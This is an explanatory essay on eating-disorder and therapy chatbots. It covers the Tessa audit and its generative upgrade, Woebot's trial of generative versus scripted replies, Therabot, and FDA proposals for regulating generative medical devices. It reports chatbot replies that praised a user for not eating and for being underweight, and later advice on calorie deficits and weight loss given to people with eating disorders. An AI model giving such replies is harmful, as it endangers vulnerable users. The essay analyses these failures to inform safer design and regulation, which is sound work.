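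A randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), assigned 700 high-risk women to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell about 0.2 standard deviations further in the chatbot group at both three and six months. Overall eating-disorder symptoms fell 0.29 standard deviations further at three months, but the difference was no longer significant at six. The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far women had adopted thinness as an ideal. At six months, the odds of still being free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high with the chatbot (odds ratio 2.13, 95% interval 1.26 to 3.59). These benefits are modest, but a scripted chatbot is cheap to offer to many people.

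*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the researchers' review of 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and about 105,000 messages from the chatbot, Tessa. They found that some replies that seemed harmless on their own were harmful in context. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal and one user answered "Don't eat", it told her to "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". Another user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied that it was awesome that she could recognise such a moment.

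A clinician who read those replies in a list would probably have approved them. They failed because the designers had attached the same reply to every possible answer. With a closed set of replies, a reviewer can read everything the system can say, but not every user message it might say it in response to. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral thanks, though Chan and colleagues admit that the new reply to "Don't eat" still doesn't address the problem.

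The audit also found faults typical of finite-state systems. A user wrote that negative conversations were "only hurting myself", which triggered a keyword-based crisis module and then a loop that lasted ten more lines. A reminder added in January 2020 broke the command for opting out of messages. The team fixed the faults it found and noticed only several minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments from 10 March 2020 onwards.

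Reviewers spent at most 60 hours over six months reading all these messages, or about 1.4 seconds per message. They could read that fast partly because two thirds of the messages came from the chatbot, which repeated the same lines to everyone, whereas every line would be new if the replies were generated.

Tessa wasn't a pure script, since X2AI's software used AI to classify users' answers as positive, negative or unsure. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based. It cites an exchange in which a user wrote "I hate my appearance" and similar things, and Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. But Chan and colleagues describe that reply as the standard one for every answer, and list the AI classifier among the remedies. The classifier chose between prewritten replies and did not generate text.

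### The upgrade

After the trial, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had helped fund Tessa, agreed to offer the chatbot on its website, MDedge reported. In 2022 Cass carried out what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". The upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new responses.

In late May 2023, when NEDA was about to close its human helpline, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked its chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reports that NEDA officials at first called Maxwell's claims a lie in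 a post, then deleted it after receiving screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, reproduced the problem. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May.

NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told reporters that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA "would not have approved" it. Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Rauws also said that NEDA had notified Cass earlier in 2023 of another answer outside its guidelines, and that this answer came from the generative feature. Thompson didn't know which incident Rauws meant. Even if Rauws is right, NEDA could have reported a bad answer without realising that a model had generated it.

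An earlier complaint about Tessa may not have involved generative AI. In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa told Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as a bag of chips. Rauws said the message was prewritten and did not involve generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the research team wrote it. These statements could both be true, because X2AI's platform had its own modules that could interrupt the researchers' script, but nobody has shown that the snack message came from one.

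If Rauws is right about where the harmful advice came from, it was in a closed script until an outsider complained. Michigan Public reports that the wording disappeared quickly after that. Deleting a prewritten line guarantees that the system will never send it again, but advice that a model composes can't be deleted in the same way. A grammar of approved replies would have blocked the calorie targets in 2023, but not the snack message or the praise for not eating.

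The trial and the audit were good evidence about eight scripted conversations, but neither included a generated reply. They therefore gave no reason to trust the upgraded Tessa, which kept the original's name and reputation. Maxwell's screenshots prove that the new version could give weight-loss advice to someone with an eating disorder, but they don't show how often it did.

### What generated replies offer patients

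The scripted Tessa's most common fault was failing to interpret what people wrote. One user asked whether to eat when hungry or to have three meals and two snacks, "because those aren't the same". Tessa sent a chart for rating hunger, whereas a generative model could at least have recognised the question.

Woebot Health, which made a well-known scripted therapy chatbot, compared the two designs directly. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* *Intervention*, randomised 160 adults to two weeks with either a generative or a rules-based version of the same limited product. The generative version used OpenAI models that are now very old, behind several layers of checks:

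- A classifier looked for signs that the user might harm themselves or others, and kept any such message away from the LLM.
- Another classifier caught off-topic messages and attempts to override the instructions.
- The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.
- Ordinary code checked the format of each reply and searched it for banned words.

Users agreed with the chatbot's summary of their problem 98% of the time in the generative group (286 of 292) and 69% in the rules-based group (178 of 258). The two groups were about equally satisfied and felt about the same bond with the chatbot. Participants apparently couldn't tell which version they had. Two thirds of the generative group guessed correctly, but only one third of the rules-based group did, so if everyone had to choose, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version.

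The company's staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. If the replies were independent, the zero-failure formula puts the failure rate below about 0.14%. But the replies went to only 81 people, and if failures depend mostly on who is writing, the limit is closer to 3.6% of users. No rule covered alcohol, so staff passed a reply telling a user who wrote only of feeling "hungover" that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

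The trial supports the claim that generation improves understanding, but it was too small to establish differences between the groups. It also didn't measure symptoms, so it can't show whether patients get better.

Evidence on symptoms comes from Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project and co-wrote the Tessa audit, described it to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), models trained on peer-support forums and on therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective responses. The team then had experts write the training conversations by hand. *The Digital Mirror*, a review, describes a one-month randomised trial of the resulting chatbot with 210 patients. Jacobson reported strong improvements in depression, anxiety and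 eating-disorder symptoms.

Throughout that trial, a classifier flagged possible crises, staff reviewed all messages in near real time, and clinicians stepped in when necessary. The result supports using the chatbot with a clinical team behind it. A company that released the same model without the team would repeat the mistake made with Tessa, which was to rely on evidence from a different system.

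Scripts can also relieve symptoms. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that in the first trial of Woebot, two weeks of use reduced students' depression by about 0.44 standard deviations more than written information did, with no significant difference in anxiety. A meta-analysis of AI-based chatbots, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found similar results, with a reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies and almost no reduction in anxiety across eight.

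Reviews don't always distinguish scripted chatbots from generative ones. *The Digital Mirror* lists Woebot among the first generative therapy systems, although Woebot was scripted before Campellone and colleagues added generation to it. A reader could easily credit generative chatbots with results from a scripted one.

Woebot Health closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate LLMs. Other groups still build scripted chatbots. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule-based chatbot's first six months of public use.

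### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's rules already require well-controlled clinical trials as well as software validation for therapeutic software without AI, because a program can follow its script perfectly in exhaustive tests and still not help anyone. A generative device is much harder to validate, so the FDA has to rely more on the trial.

On 6 November 2025 the advisory committee considered a hypothetical case: an LLM that a doctor prescribes to adults with major depression who aren't in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) and the fuller minutes record what members wanted to see. Before approval, they asked for:

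- comparison groups better than a waiting list, which was the control in Tessa's trial;
- outcomes beyond a standard depression questionnaire, such as how well patients function in daily life;
- the rate at which the device misses safety events such as suicidal thoughts;
- evaluation in steps, starting with a clinician overseeing the device.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding comparison of this kind in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomised 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT, or assessments alone.

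The committee wanted manufacturers to watch for changes in performance, overuse and drift away from the intended purpose after approval. Speakers disagreed about whether that could work. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, said systems that change constantly are nearly impossible to evaluate, particularly for an agency short of staff. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine drift before approval. Jacobson thought developers should test continuously and the FDA should audit how they do it.

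The FDA (2026) followed this with a discussion paper in August. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA accepts in the paper that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. It suggests a "competency-based assessment" modelled on how doctors are assessed, through exams, supervision and public reporting. A device would first take benchmark tests, then undergo some real-world testing. According to Digital Health Insights, the real-world testing could range from a limited analysis of past cases to a full shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a clinic without affecting care.

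The comparison with doctors is sensible, since nobody verifies a doctor exhaustively either, but a doctor is much the same a month after passing an exam, while a provider can replace a hosted model overnight. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, whoever supplied the model. The FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would let manufacturers detect a supplier's updates. The Tessa case suggests that a contract is not enough, because NEDA and Cass had one and still dispute whether NEDA knew about the upgrade. A technical control that refused any unapproved version would have settled that question.

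The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for strong monitoring afterwards. This would bring useful devices to patients sooner, but patients would encounter some failures that earlier testing might have caught. Monitoring would have to be much better than it was for Tessa, whose public withdrawal followed one user's screenshots.

None of this is policy yet. According to its web page, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. A pilot programme exempts some companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One of these companies, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent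 to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.
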